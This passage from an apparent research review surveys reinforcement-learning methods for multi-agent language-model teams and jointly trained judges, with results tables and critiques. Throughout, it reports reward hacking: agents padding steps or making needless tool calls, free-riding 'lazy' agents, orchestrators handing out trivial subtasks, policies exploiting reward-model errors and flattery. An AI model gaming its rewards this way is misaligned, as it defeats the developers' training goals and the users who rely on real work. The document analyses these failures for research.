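Feng and colleagues report average relative gains of 5.6 per cent in mathematics and 15.2 per cent in search, or 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over several benchmarks and 16 answers per question.

| Task and model size | Agents' weights | Single model, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
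| Mathematics, 4 billion | separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7 billion | separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS did better in all eight comparisons, but about three quarters of its average gain in search comes from the last row, where the GRPO team had collapsed. In the other three search comparisons, the gain was between 1 and 2.4 points. Agent-level normalisation therefore seems to improve ordinary runs modestly and to have prevented a collapse at least once.

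The researchers also changed the mean and the standard deviation separately in the configuration that had collapsed. The results follow the order the formula predicts for the ten-run example.

| Mean taken from | Standard deviation taken from | Factor in the ten-run example | Search accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Team | 4.6 | 28.0 |
| Agent | Team | 2.8 | 39.1 |
| Team | Agent | 1.6 | 42.9 |
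| Agent | Agent | 1.0 | 43.8 |

A simpler option is to skip dividing by a standard deviation, as RLOO and the MAGRPO method for teams do. The single failure among 64 outputs would then get about −1 instead of −7.9. In the ten-run example, no advantage could be larger than 0.9 in either direction. Zhang and colleagues considered and rejected this approach because extreme values can dominate when rewards vary widely. This matters for learned reward models with no fixed scale, but less for rewards between 0 and 1. Neither they nor Feng and colleagues included this approach in their ablations.

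### Comparing actions that answer the same prompt

Dr. MAS still compares actions taken in different situations. A search agent's first and third queries respond to different prompts, because the third prompt includes the results of the earlier searches. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger-MAS* that GRPO's baseline is fair only when all the outputs in a group answer the same prompt. If a team runs the same task four times, only the first agent's first prompt is certain to be identical across runs. After that, each prompt contains a different history, so a group limited to identical prompts would have only one member.

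Their method, AT-GRPO, builds a new group at every agent's turn:

1. The agent generates four candidate actions from the same prompt.
2. Each candidate gets a reward, which is the team's reward plus a local reward for the agent's own task.
3. The method normalises the four rewards within the group to obtain the advantages.
4. The team carries out the candidate with the highest reward, and the next agent continues from there.

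Every turn contributes four candidates to its own baseline, so an agent that acts often in failed runs can't distort the statistics for its other turns. However, every action needs its own score. In programming, the coder's local reward depends mostly on the share of reference tests that its program passes, and the tester's depends on whether a known correct solution passes the tests it wrote. In route planning, the planner gets credit for a move that lies on a shortest path. Many practical tasks have no such check for intermediate steps.

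Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also assumes that the best immediate reward leads to the best final result, and the paper's proof of optimality depends on this. The assumption can fail in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, because pushing one box into place may block another. The agents also train mostly on the results of their best candidates, although in use they get only one attempt per turn.

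Zhao and colleagues trained teams of two agents built on Qwen3. The table gives percentage accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter version. Plan-Path is a route-planning task, and LiveCodeBench and CodeContests are programming tests. In the last row, each agent has its own weights.

| Method | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, GRPO | 14.0 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
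| Team, untrained | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 36.6 |
| Team, GRPO | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, shared weights | 96.0 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 50.0 |
| Team, AT-GRPO, separate weights | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 57.0 |

The paper's main result is an increase from 14–47 per cent to 96–99.5 per cent on long planning tasks. This compares a trained team with a single trained model, so the increase includes the benefit of having a team. Compared with a team trained with ordinary GRPO, AT-GRPO did much better on Sokoban but no better on Plan-Path. The Sokoban gain also depended on the model, since the 1.7-billion-parameter team rose only from 1 per cent to 10–11.5 per cent.

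The programming and mathematics results are better evidence that ordinary grouping does harm. On all three tests, the team did worse after training with GRPO than with no training, while AT-GRPO improved its results. The researchers attribute the decline to a baseline that mixes unlike situations. But AT-GRPO also changes the sampling and the choice of which action to carry out, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes from those of the grouping. The comparison also measures accuracy rather than gradient stability, so the link to unstable gradients is an inference.

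Detailed local rewards were not essential in the planning tasks. When the researchers rewarded only final success and correct format, accuracy fell from 96 to 93 per cent on Sokoban and from 93 to 89 per cent on Plan-Path. Training taught the agents to interpret one another's output. In one Sokoban example, a tool-using agent calculated the route a box should take. Before training, the planning agent followed that route itself and walked into a wall. After training, it went behind the box and pushed it.

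### What steadier updates leave unsolved

None of these methods stops an agent's partners from changing as they learn. Developers can avoid this by freezing the subagents and training only the orchestrator, but then the subagents don't learn.

Training can also be stable when the reward is flawed. StableReinforce would smoothly train a reward model on labels that favour longer answers, and Dr. MAS would smoothly train a team of agents whose final answers are graded by a biased judge. Stability could sometimes make reward hacking worse, because a run that would otherwise have collapsed continues long enough for the policy to learn to exploit the flaw.

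Credit assignment remains the largest gap for teams of agents, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a search agent makes two queries in a successful run, one that finds the answer and one that returns nothing useful. Dr. MAS gives both the same positive advantage. AT-GRPO can distinguish the queries only if the reward scores each one. JoyAgents-R1 can do so only by rerunning the rest of the task from each alternative.

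## Do jointly trained agents share the work?

When a team shares one reward, an agent that adds nothing receives the same advantage as the agent that solved the task. Suppose two agents attempt a problem together four times and succeed once. In the successful run, the first agent works out the answer and the second sends a blank message. GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73, so training makes the blank message more likely too. Researchers call an agent lazy when it free-rides, contributing little while receiving the team's reward.

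One success after a blank message does not permanently teach an agent to send blanks, because blank messages also turn up in failed runs, where they get negative advantages. A message that raises the team's success rate also gets a higher reward on average than a blank one, but the difference can be small. If the team succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the second agent checks the work and 75 per cent when it sends a blank, it takes about a thousand runs of each kind to tell reliably which is better. Until then, a slight bias towards short or easy messages can determine what the agent learns.

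### Lazy agents in a two-agent reasoning system

*ReMA* (2025) introduced a two-agent team for reasoning problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the calculations. They take turns, share weights and differ only in their instructions. In mathematics, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, and every turn in a run receives the same advantage.

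*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this training made the reasoning agent do little of the work. It often sent blank messages, or just summarised or copied what the meta-thinking agent had written.

The researchers measured a message's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and computing the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next message with and without the block. A copied message scores low because the next agent can find the same content elsewhere. A high score does not mean a message was useful, since a convincing mistake also changes the predictions.

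Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training of a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent, a difference of only three problems, so training did little harm but did not help. Adding an instruction against trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence and brought accuracy to 75.6 per cent.

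Zhang and colleagues attribute lazy messages to the loss function as well as the shared reward. ReMA averages its loss over the turns in a run, so each turn in a run of T turns has a weight of 1/T. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both succeed, training reinforces each turn of the short run three times as strongly. Runs with lazy messages had fewer turns early in training, which gave those messages an advantage.

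This explanation is incomplete. According to the paper, training penalises a short failed run less than a long one, but the same 1/T weight also makes the penalty on each turn of the short run larger. If short and long runs succeeded equally often, the two effects would roughly cancel. The experiments give better support. Putting the averaging back into the final method lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 7.5 points, although the two largest drops were only two and three problems.

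That final method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes:

- It removes the averaging over turns.
- It adds a bonus for influential messages. The method averages each message's influence with that of similar messages in other runs, so that the bonus depends less on one choice of words. (As printed, the formula gives influential messages a negative score, presumably through a slip of sign.)
- It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier messages and start again. A restart earns +1 if dropping those messages makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse.

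The table shows average accuracy in per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, GRPO | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

The agents trained with ReMA did worse than a single trained model, while those trained with Dr. MAMR did better. With Dr. MAMR, both agents' influence grew during training and the 7-billion-parameter run stayed stable, whereas ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps. The influence bonus could encourage reward hacking, because an agent can change the next message by writing something odd as well as something helpful.

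### Crediting an agent by removing it

Another way to discourage free-riding is to estimate how the team would have done without each agent. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's added contribution across every order in which the agents could join the team. Suppose a planner has two helpers, one that searches and one that calculates, and the chance of a correct answer depends on which of them take part.

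| Helpers taking part | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Search only | 0.6 |
| Calculation only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The search agent adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.6 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The calculation agent adds 0.1 or 0.3, for a value of 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, which is what the helpers together add to the planner's own 0.2. Shapley values take much more computation as helpers are added, because two helpers form four combinations and ten form 1,024.

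*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduced SHARP, which approximates the Shapley value by masking one worker at a time in a finished run. A worker's credit is the reward with its output minus the reward without it. In the example, the search agent would average 0.6 and the calculation agent 0.3. These credits sum to 0.9 rather than 0.7 because each agent gets full credit for the part of the reward that requires both.

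The shortcut can also give agents too little credit. If two search agents would each find the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. If the chance of success is 0.9 when either is present, the Shapley value would give each of them 0.35. Zero credit may discourage duplicated work, but it could also teach both agents to stop searching.

SHARP trains a planner and its workers with one shared set of weights. Each agent's reward combines the team's result, the agent's individual credit and a small amount for valid tool calls. An automatic check compares the team's result with a known answer. The planner's credit depends on the average positive credit of its workers. SHARP then normalises each agent's rewards separately, much as Dr. MAS does.

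On MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several facts, an 8-billion-parameter team scored 47.0 per cent without individual credit. Crediting only the planner raised the score to 47.6, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0, and crediting both raised it to 50.8. The test has 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight questions. The paper's main claim is a 14 per cent relative improvement over the average of other multi-agent systems, one of which is an untrained team. SHARP beat MATPO, the strongest trained competitor, by an average of 1.75 percentage points across four benchmarks.

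Computing the credit nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The finished team used slightly fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

The credits also show that many subagents contribute little. After training with SHARP, the share of subagents with positive credit rose from 11.0 to 13.0 per cent, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent. For more than 80 per cent of subagents, masking the subagent made no difference to whether the answer was correct. Some of these were probably redundant, and others belonged to runs that would have failed anyway.

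The credit assigned to an agent can be no more accurate than the reward used to calculate it. In one test question, about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, a subagent correctly reported that no formal parties existed yet, and the planner answered accordingly. When that report was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which matched the incorrect expected answer, so SHARP classed the subagent as harmful.

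Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, also assign credit by removing agents, using pairs in which one agent thinks and the other solves. The method often improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the gains varied with the model and the dataset.

### Crediting a message by replacing it

Removing an agent puts its partners in a situation they would not normally meet. In one of SHARP's published examples, the planner noticed that the subagent's response was masked and fell back on what it remembered. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, keep every agent and replace one message instead. Their method, C3, works as follows:

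1. It returns to the point in a recorded run where an agent was about to write.
2. The agent writes several alternative messages from the same context.
3. The rest of the team finishes the task from each alternative, once or several times, and the method averages the final rewards.
4. Each message's advantage is its average reward minus the average for the other alternatives.

Suppose a reasoner writes two plans, and an actor writes four solutions from each. Three solutions from plan A are correct, but only one from plan B is. Plan A's advantage is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and plan B's is −0.5. The same solutions also determine the actor's advantages. Each correct solution from plan A gets 1 − 2/3 = +0.33, because two of the other three solutions from that plan are also correct. The only correct solution from plan B gets +1, because the other three failed. With a single shared reward, all four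 correct solutions would get the same advantage.

This arrangement takes 10 messages (two plans and eight solutions), while eight separate runs would take 16. C3 follows every alternative to the final result, whereas AT-GRPO follows only the best one, so C3 needs no separate score for intermediate steps.

Chen and colleagues trained a pair of 4-billion-parameter agents on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using five random seeds per method. On MATH500, C3 reached 82.8 per cent, compared with 74.5 for MAGRPO and 69.3 for MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central value function for the team. On easier school problems, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4 per cent.

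These tests limited the models' output to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the starting model by only 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2, though this comparison used different benchmarks and a single run per method. Part of the large gain on MATH500 may therefore have come from learning to finish within the shorter limit.

The C3 paper also tests its credits directly, which is rare in this field. It ran 16 new continuations of each alternative and ranked the alternatives by average reward. C3's rankings, based on four continuations, correlated at 0.69 with this reference ranking. Two independent reference rankings correlated with each other at 0.73, so 0.69 is close to the highest score C3 could expect. A model trained on C3's data to predict the value of each message reached only 0.29.

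Credit estimates become much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and ranked the opening messages separately with each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. In the longest chain, the opening message made little difference to the outcome, so there was almost no effect to detect. With four alternatives at each point and four continuations of each, assigning credit to every message in the ten-agent chain would require generating 760 messages per task, and the credit for the first message would still be mostly noise.

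Replacing a message also requires a record of everything that affects the later agents, including tool results and stored memories. Resetting the conversation does not undo changes an agent has already made to a live database.

### Scoring roles and turns directly

A developer can avoid most reruns by scoring each role or turn on its own, as AT-GRPO does with its local rewards. These scores are easy to compute when a suitable check exists, but each role needs its own check. Detailed local rewards are not always worth designing, since AT-GRPO did almost as well on planning tasks without them.

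According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), M-GRPO calculates two advantages for each agent. The first reflects the agent's overall contribution, estimated by comparing different team compositions, and the second comes from ordinary GRPO within the agent's own work.

A judge model can also assign credit. In *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the whole run and writes an assessment of each agent, and further model calls use these assessments to rewrite the agents' instructions. In Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball together, a team of 20 agents scored 22.9 after five rounds, compared with 14.3 for the best competing method. The agents' weights never changed, so the result does not show whether such judgements would be reliable as a reward in reinforcement learning.

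Every added score is another proxy reward that agents can exploit. Zhang describes policies that pad their work with extra steps when a reward model scores each step, or make needless tool calls when each successful call earns credit. One remedy is to reward a tool call only if the whole task succeeds, but this brings back some of the original uncertainty about which agent deserves the reward.

### Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Kimi K2.5

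Moonshot AI's method for Kimi K2.5, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), trains only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen copies of the model from earlier in training, and the orchestrator receives their reports in the same way as search engine results. Moonshot AI chose this design because knowing whether the final answer is correct isn't enough to tell which subagents did well. To save computation, training starts with small subagents and later switches to larger ones.

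The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards creating subagents, the second rewards the share of subtasks they complete, and the third rewards the quality of the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the final result is rewarded.

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, to counter serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. Early in training, it may divide tasks so badly that it scores better working alone, and then it never gets the practice it needs to divide them well. The reward keeps it trying, but also encourages spurious parallelism, in which it creates many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. The second term reduces the reward for subtasks that go unfinished, though the orchestrator could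 respond by assigning trivial ones that are sure to finish.

An invented example shows how the terms interact. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1 and both weights start at 0.3.

| Orchestrator's behaviour | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Reward at first | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Works alone, creates subagents that never finish | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
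| Works alone, hands out trivial subtasks | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Divides the task clumsily | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.50 |
| Divides the task well | 0.75 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 0.75 |

At first, the orchestrator receives more reward for even a clumsy division than for working alone, which counters serial collapse. It receives still more for handing out trivial subtasks, so it could settle on that before it learns to divide tasks well. Reducing the weights to zero removes this incentive, but if they fall too soon, the orchestrator may return to working alone because a clumsy division then receives less reward. Even at the end, these three terms do not penalize pointless subagents unless they harm the result.

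Kimi Team also limits runs by their critical steps, which count the time spent waiting for the slowest subagent at each stage:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 10 and 40, the stage counts as 1 + 40 = 41 critical steps. Dividing the subagents' 60 steps evenly gives 1 + 20 = 21. The limit therefore favours dividing work evenly over simply adding subagents. Critical steps do not measure total computation, because 30 subagents taking 20 steps each would also give 21.

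The training tasks also encourage the orchestrator to work in parallel. Many involve wide searches or long documents that a single agent could hardly get through within its limits, although the prompts contain no instruction to split the work.

### What the swarm achieved

Accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose during training. On WideSearch, which involves collecting large sets of facts from the web, the swarm had an F1 score of 79.0 per cent, compared with 72.8 per cent for a single K2.5 agent. F1 combines the share of required items an agent finds with the share of its items that are correct. The swarm also reached the same F1 levels 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent.

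On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts, the swarm scored 78.4 per cent and a single agent scored 60.6 per cent. However, a single agent that cleared its history when its context filled up scored 74.9 per cent. Most of the swarm's lead may come from keeping each agent's context short, which a single agent can also do.

These results also do not compare the systems with equal amounts of computation. Kimi Team allowed each subagent up to 100 steps in both tests, so the swarm could save time while using more computation.

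The published comparisons are between the finished swarm and single agents. They do not test an untrained orchestrator with the same subagents, measure what each reward term contributed, or test whether training the subagents would have helped. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not disclosed how quickly the two weights fall, or enough about its data and ablations for outsiders to reproduce the method. The results show that the whole system works well on broad searches, but not that PARL's particular reward is the reason.

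### Freezing subagents or training them

Moonshot's next version, Kimi K2.6, raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300 and of coordinated steps from 1,500 to 4,000. Zhang treats these figures as evidence of how far the product can scale, not how Moonshot trained it, so they do not show whether the subagents are still frozen. In May 2026, Zhang also examined public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and found descriptions of subagents, but no information on whether reinforcement learning covers their coordination.

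Academic groups train subagents as well as planners. SHARP and MATPO use one model for both roles, and M-GRPO and WideSeek-R1 also train both. Most academic training runs are small, at about 100 steps or fewer.

Freezing the subagents gives the orchestrator a stable environment and means only the orchestrator needs to be assigned credit. It also prevents the subagents from learning to contribute little. These benefits matter most in large swarms, because C3's credits were already unreliable for the first message in chains of five agents.

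Frozen subagents, however, cannot learn to follow the orchestrator's style of instruction or to report the information it needs. AT-GRPO's agents did learn to interpret one another's output. When only the orchestrator adapts, it may learn to work around weaknesses that disappear when the developer installs a better subagent. PARL's switch from small to larger subagents suggests a compromise in which the developer freezes the subagents for a while, then replaces them with newer copies.

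SHARP gives some indirect evidence that training both the planner and the workers matters, because crediting them together helped far more than crediting either alone. But the workers kept learning from the team's reward in every version, so SHARP did not test freezing them. Neither Kimi Team nor SHARP reports training the same team both with frozen workers and with workers that learn.

### When do parallel subagents help?

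Dividing the work is only worthwhile if the team does better than one agent with the same resources. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* on tasks that require building a whole program. They compared a single Codex agent with one that could delegate to subagents running the same model. The main agent typically started 7 to 10 subagents. On ProgramBench, agents can run the program they have to rebuild, while on NL2Repo they get only a written specification. The table shows the percentage of hidden tests passed on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark.

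| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 | 70.6 | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 71.0 | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 84.2 | 2.6 times |

At equal cost, the single agent matched or beat the team. The gains are also uncertain, because two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and one task accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points gained with GPT-6.1 Sol.

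Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, but that advantage shrank from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The older model often stopped once its own narrow checks passed. A one-sentence instruction to start by examining the original program thoroughly raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by half, while subagents almost quadrupled the cost. The newer model worked longer without that instruction, which left less for subagents to add.

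In runs lasting many hours, a team with subagents ended clearly ahead of a single agent at equal cost on one of three hard tasks, and behind on another. Part of the benefit came from starting with an empty conversation, since a single agent also made faster early progress when the researchers restarted it that way.

These findings are compatible with Kimi's gains on WideSearch, since a broad search breaks into many separate look-ups, while the parts of a program have to fit together. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* compared finished products, so it does not show what joint training would add. But it shows that the quality of the subagents matters. When Lyu and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for the subagents and kept GPT-5.6 Sol as the main agent, the team of agents cost more than a single agent and scored over 2 points lower on both benchmarks.

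## What happens when the judge learns alongside the agents, or they compete for its approval?

During training, agents adapt to whatever scores them, whether a reward model, a verifier or a judge model. If the evaluator also learns from the agents' outputs, both sides change during training, much as two jointly trained agents do. When agents compete for the same judge's approval, each learns to produce whatever wins the comparison, even if it is untrue.

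### Retraining the reward model on the policy's answers

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, so many developers use iterated RLHF. They collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and train the policy again.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this loop creates a problem of its own. A policy update makes some answers more likely, which changes the average score under the current reward model. It also changes the answers that the next reward model will learn from, and so changes future scores. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's parameters after retraining on the policy's answers, and J for the policy's objective, its average score minus the KL penalty. The full gradient is then

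dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ)

PPO and similar algorithms follow only the first term, because they treat the reward model as fixed. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term, captures the policy's influence on the next reward model. They show that including this term is equivalent to adding a correction to each answer's reward. The correction estimates how much the policy's scores would rise or fall if the reward model were trained on that answer.

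The exact correction is too expensive to compute for a large model, so the researchers approximate it by the effect of one training step on the answer's own score. If the reward model learns from true quality U by minimising squared error, the approximation is

correction = −(r − U) · s

where r is the current score and s measures how strongly a training step on the answer would move that score. Suppose one answer scores 8 but is worth 5, and another scores 6.5 but is worth 7. With s equal to 1 and a weight of 0.5 on the correction, the first answer's reward falls to 6.5 and the second's rises to 6.75. Ordinary training would favour the overrated answer, while the corrected version, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), favours the better one.

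In practice, the labels define U. If annotators favour flattery, training on a flattering answer raises its score, so the correction rewards flattery. FPO therefore protects against errors that retraining would fix, but not against errors in the labels themselves.

### Evidence for alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term alignment collapse for a cycle in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining fails to stop it. They mainly attribute this to retraining on the exploitative answers, which reinforces the errors. An appendix describes a different pattern, in which the reward model corrects one error but the policy has already moved on to another.

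They demonstrated the collapse in small simulations without language models. In one, an answer is a list of 50 numbers. Only the first three affect quality, and the best value for each of them is 2. The reward model is a weighted sum, which has no peak and so cannot represent a best value. The ordinary policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true quality fell. The FPO policy stayed close to the ideal answer.

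A second simulation, which used a small neural network as the reward model, gave similar results. But even without FPO, widening the network's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping all the past training data also let the ordinary policy approach the best answer, but enlarging the store of recent examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, and this condition failed at all 81 points the researchers tested. Even so, the approximate correction usually pointed in nearly the same direction as a more exact one.

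The language-model experiment is weaker evidence. Llama-3.2-1B generated eight short answers to each of 500 prompts, and training reinforced the highest-scoring answer, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human annotators. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the finished policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The FPO version won 63.2 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties, but it had used the stand-in annotator's preferences to choose answers during training, which the ordinary policy could not do. A practical version, which estimates the error from how scores changed in the last retraining, won 54.6 per cent, and nearly half of its comparisons were ties.

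The stand-in annotator also rated an answer by the probability it assigned to the text. Because this annotator was a copy of the starting model, the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to that model, as a KL penalty does. The experiment compared finished policies and did not show true quality collapsing during ordinary training.

### Retraining can also reduce over-optimisation

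Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that over-optimisation usually shrank from round to round. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model each round still had a positive true score at that divergence.

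Keeping every round's comparisons and restarting the policy each round gave the best results. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to declining variety in the policy's answers, so the result is not clear evidence of the cycle that Gauthier and colleagues describe. Most methods improved little after the third round, and every method still over-optimised to some extent.

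Both studies support keeping old data. A reward model trained only on recent answers can lose earlier corrections, and restarting the policy discards the exploits it has learned. Alignment collapse therefore looks like a risk mainly for small reward models trained mostly on recent answers, although neither study used human labels or a large policy.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) examined robot and driving policies that act on camera images and repeatedly retrain on their own attempts. A judge inside the loop decided whether to keep each new version, while a separate judge, isolated from training, measured the real gains. The inside judge became less reliable as the policy changed, and it passed more failed attempts as the policy failed more often. In three rounds of one run, retraining the judge on data without any failures left it unable to recognise the next policy's failures. Elsewhere,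 retraining made little difference. Freezing the judge before the loop began would have changed only 7 of 114 decisions and none of the policies kept at the end.

### Training a solver and a verifier together

Researchers can also train the evaluator by reinforcement learning. In *RL Tango* (2025), a solver writes a mathematics solution in steps, and a verifier marks each step correct or incorrect, then judges the whole solution. The two models take turns training. The solver gets a reward for matching the known answer and further rewards based on the verifier's marks. The verifier gets a reward when its overall judgement agrees with the known answer, and a smaller one for correct format, so nobody has to label the individual steps.

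This arrangement failed at first. The solver was usually wrong early in training, so the verifier quickly learned to earn most of its reward by rejecting everything, and its marks gave the solver no useful information. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution, correct or wrong, in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each of the 10 correct ones counts three times as much as a wrong one.

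*RL Tango* outperformed reinforcement learning on final answers alone, with average relative gains across three training algorithms of 25.5 per cent on five competition mathematics tests and 7.3 per cent on four other reasoning tests. Its verifier started from a 7-billion-parameter model but beat a 72-billion-parameter model on the hardest parts of a test of finding faulty steps. The known answers thus kept the verifier's overall judgement accurate, and its marks for individual steps improved too.

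### Why scored messages grow longer

A policy can pad scored messages to increase its reward, just as it can pad scored steps. Zhang reports such padding in debate-style training, where agents argue for rival answers, but does not quantify it. One remedy is to reward the outcome of the debate instead of the individual messages.

*RL Tango* divides each mark by the number of steps, so a solution with every step marked correct earns a total of 1 whether it has two steps or eight. But normalisation can bring the length incentive back. Suppose the verifier marks every step wrong in both a two-step and an eight-step solution. Each mark is −0.5 in the short one and −0.125 in the long one, so both total −1. The method then subtracts the average of all ten marks, −0.2, from each one, which changes the short solution's total to −0.6 and the long one's to +0.6. After division by the standard deviation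 of 0.15, the advantages at the start of the two solutions are −4 and +4.

The step marks therefore favour the longer of two equally bad solutions. If every step is marked correct, they favour the shorter one instead. The reward for the final answer is unaffected, so the size of the problem depends on how much weight the developer gives the step marks.

### Can a judge improve without new labels?

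Many tasks have no known answer to train a verifier on. For such tasks, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, trained three models together. A challenger writes tasks that the solver does badly on, the solver tries to answer them well, and a reward model acts as the judge. After each round, the judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs:

- The solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
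- An answer assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The order of each pair comes from how the answers were produced, so the judge never learns from its own verdicts. The table shows average scores for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
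| Judge trained on solver-challenger pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Judge trained on subtask pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Judge trained on both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

With the frozen judge, scores levelled off after about three rounds, while the full method kept improving through ten. The frozen judge still produced about four fifths of the full method's gain on checkable tasks and three fifths on open-ended ones. The judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, so the system depended on earlier preference data even though it collected none of its own.

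Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check the assumed order within each pair. It agreed with the order in 87.9 per cent of the solver-challenger pairs in the first round, but agreement later fell to about 66 per cent as the tasks became harder for both models. For the subtask pairs, agreement was 21.1 per cent in the first round, passed 50 per cent in the fourth and later reached 70 to 80 per cent, so many of the early subtask labels were probably wrong. Assembled answers also tend to be more complete, so these pairs could teach the judge to favour length, although the gains on checkable tasks suggest that it learned more than a preference for longer answers.

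Other developers freeze the judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting policy to keep the reward consistent. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, also freezes its judge because updating it would give the policy a moving target. Freezing makes the results easier to interpret, but the policy can still learn to exploit the judge's fixed errors.

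### How a policy and its judge can drift together

A policy and a judge from the same model family are likely to share some mistakes, because they learned from similar data. If both treat the same false claim as true, the judge cannot penalise the policy for making it, and training makes such claims more common. If the judge also learns from its own verdicts, those mistakes become its training labels. Eventually it may give nearly every answer a high score, and the score differences GRPO learns from would then be mostly noise.

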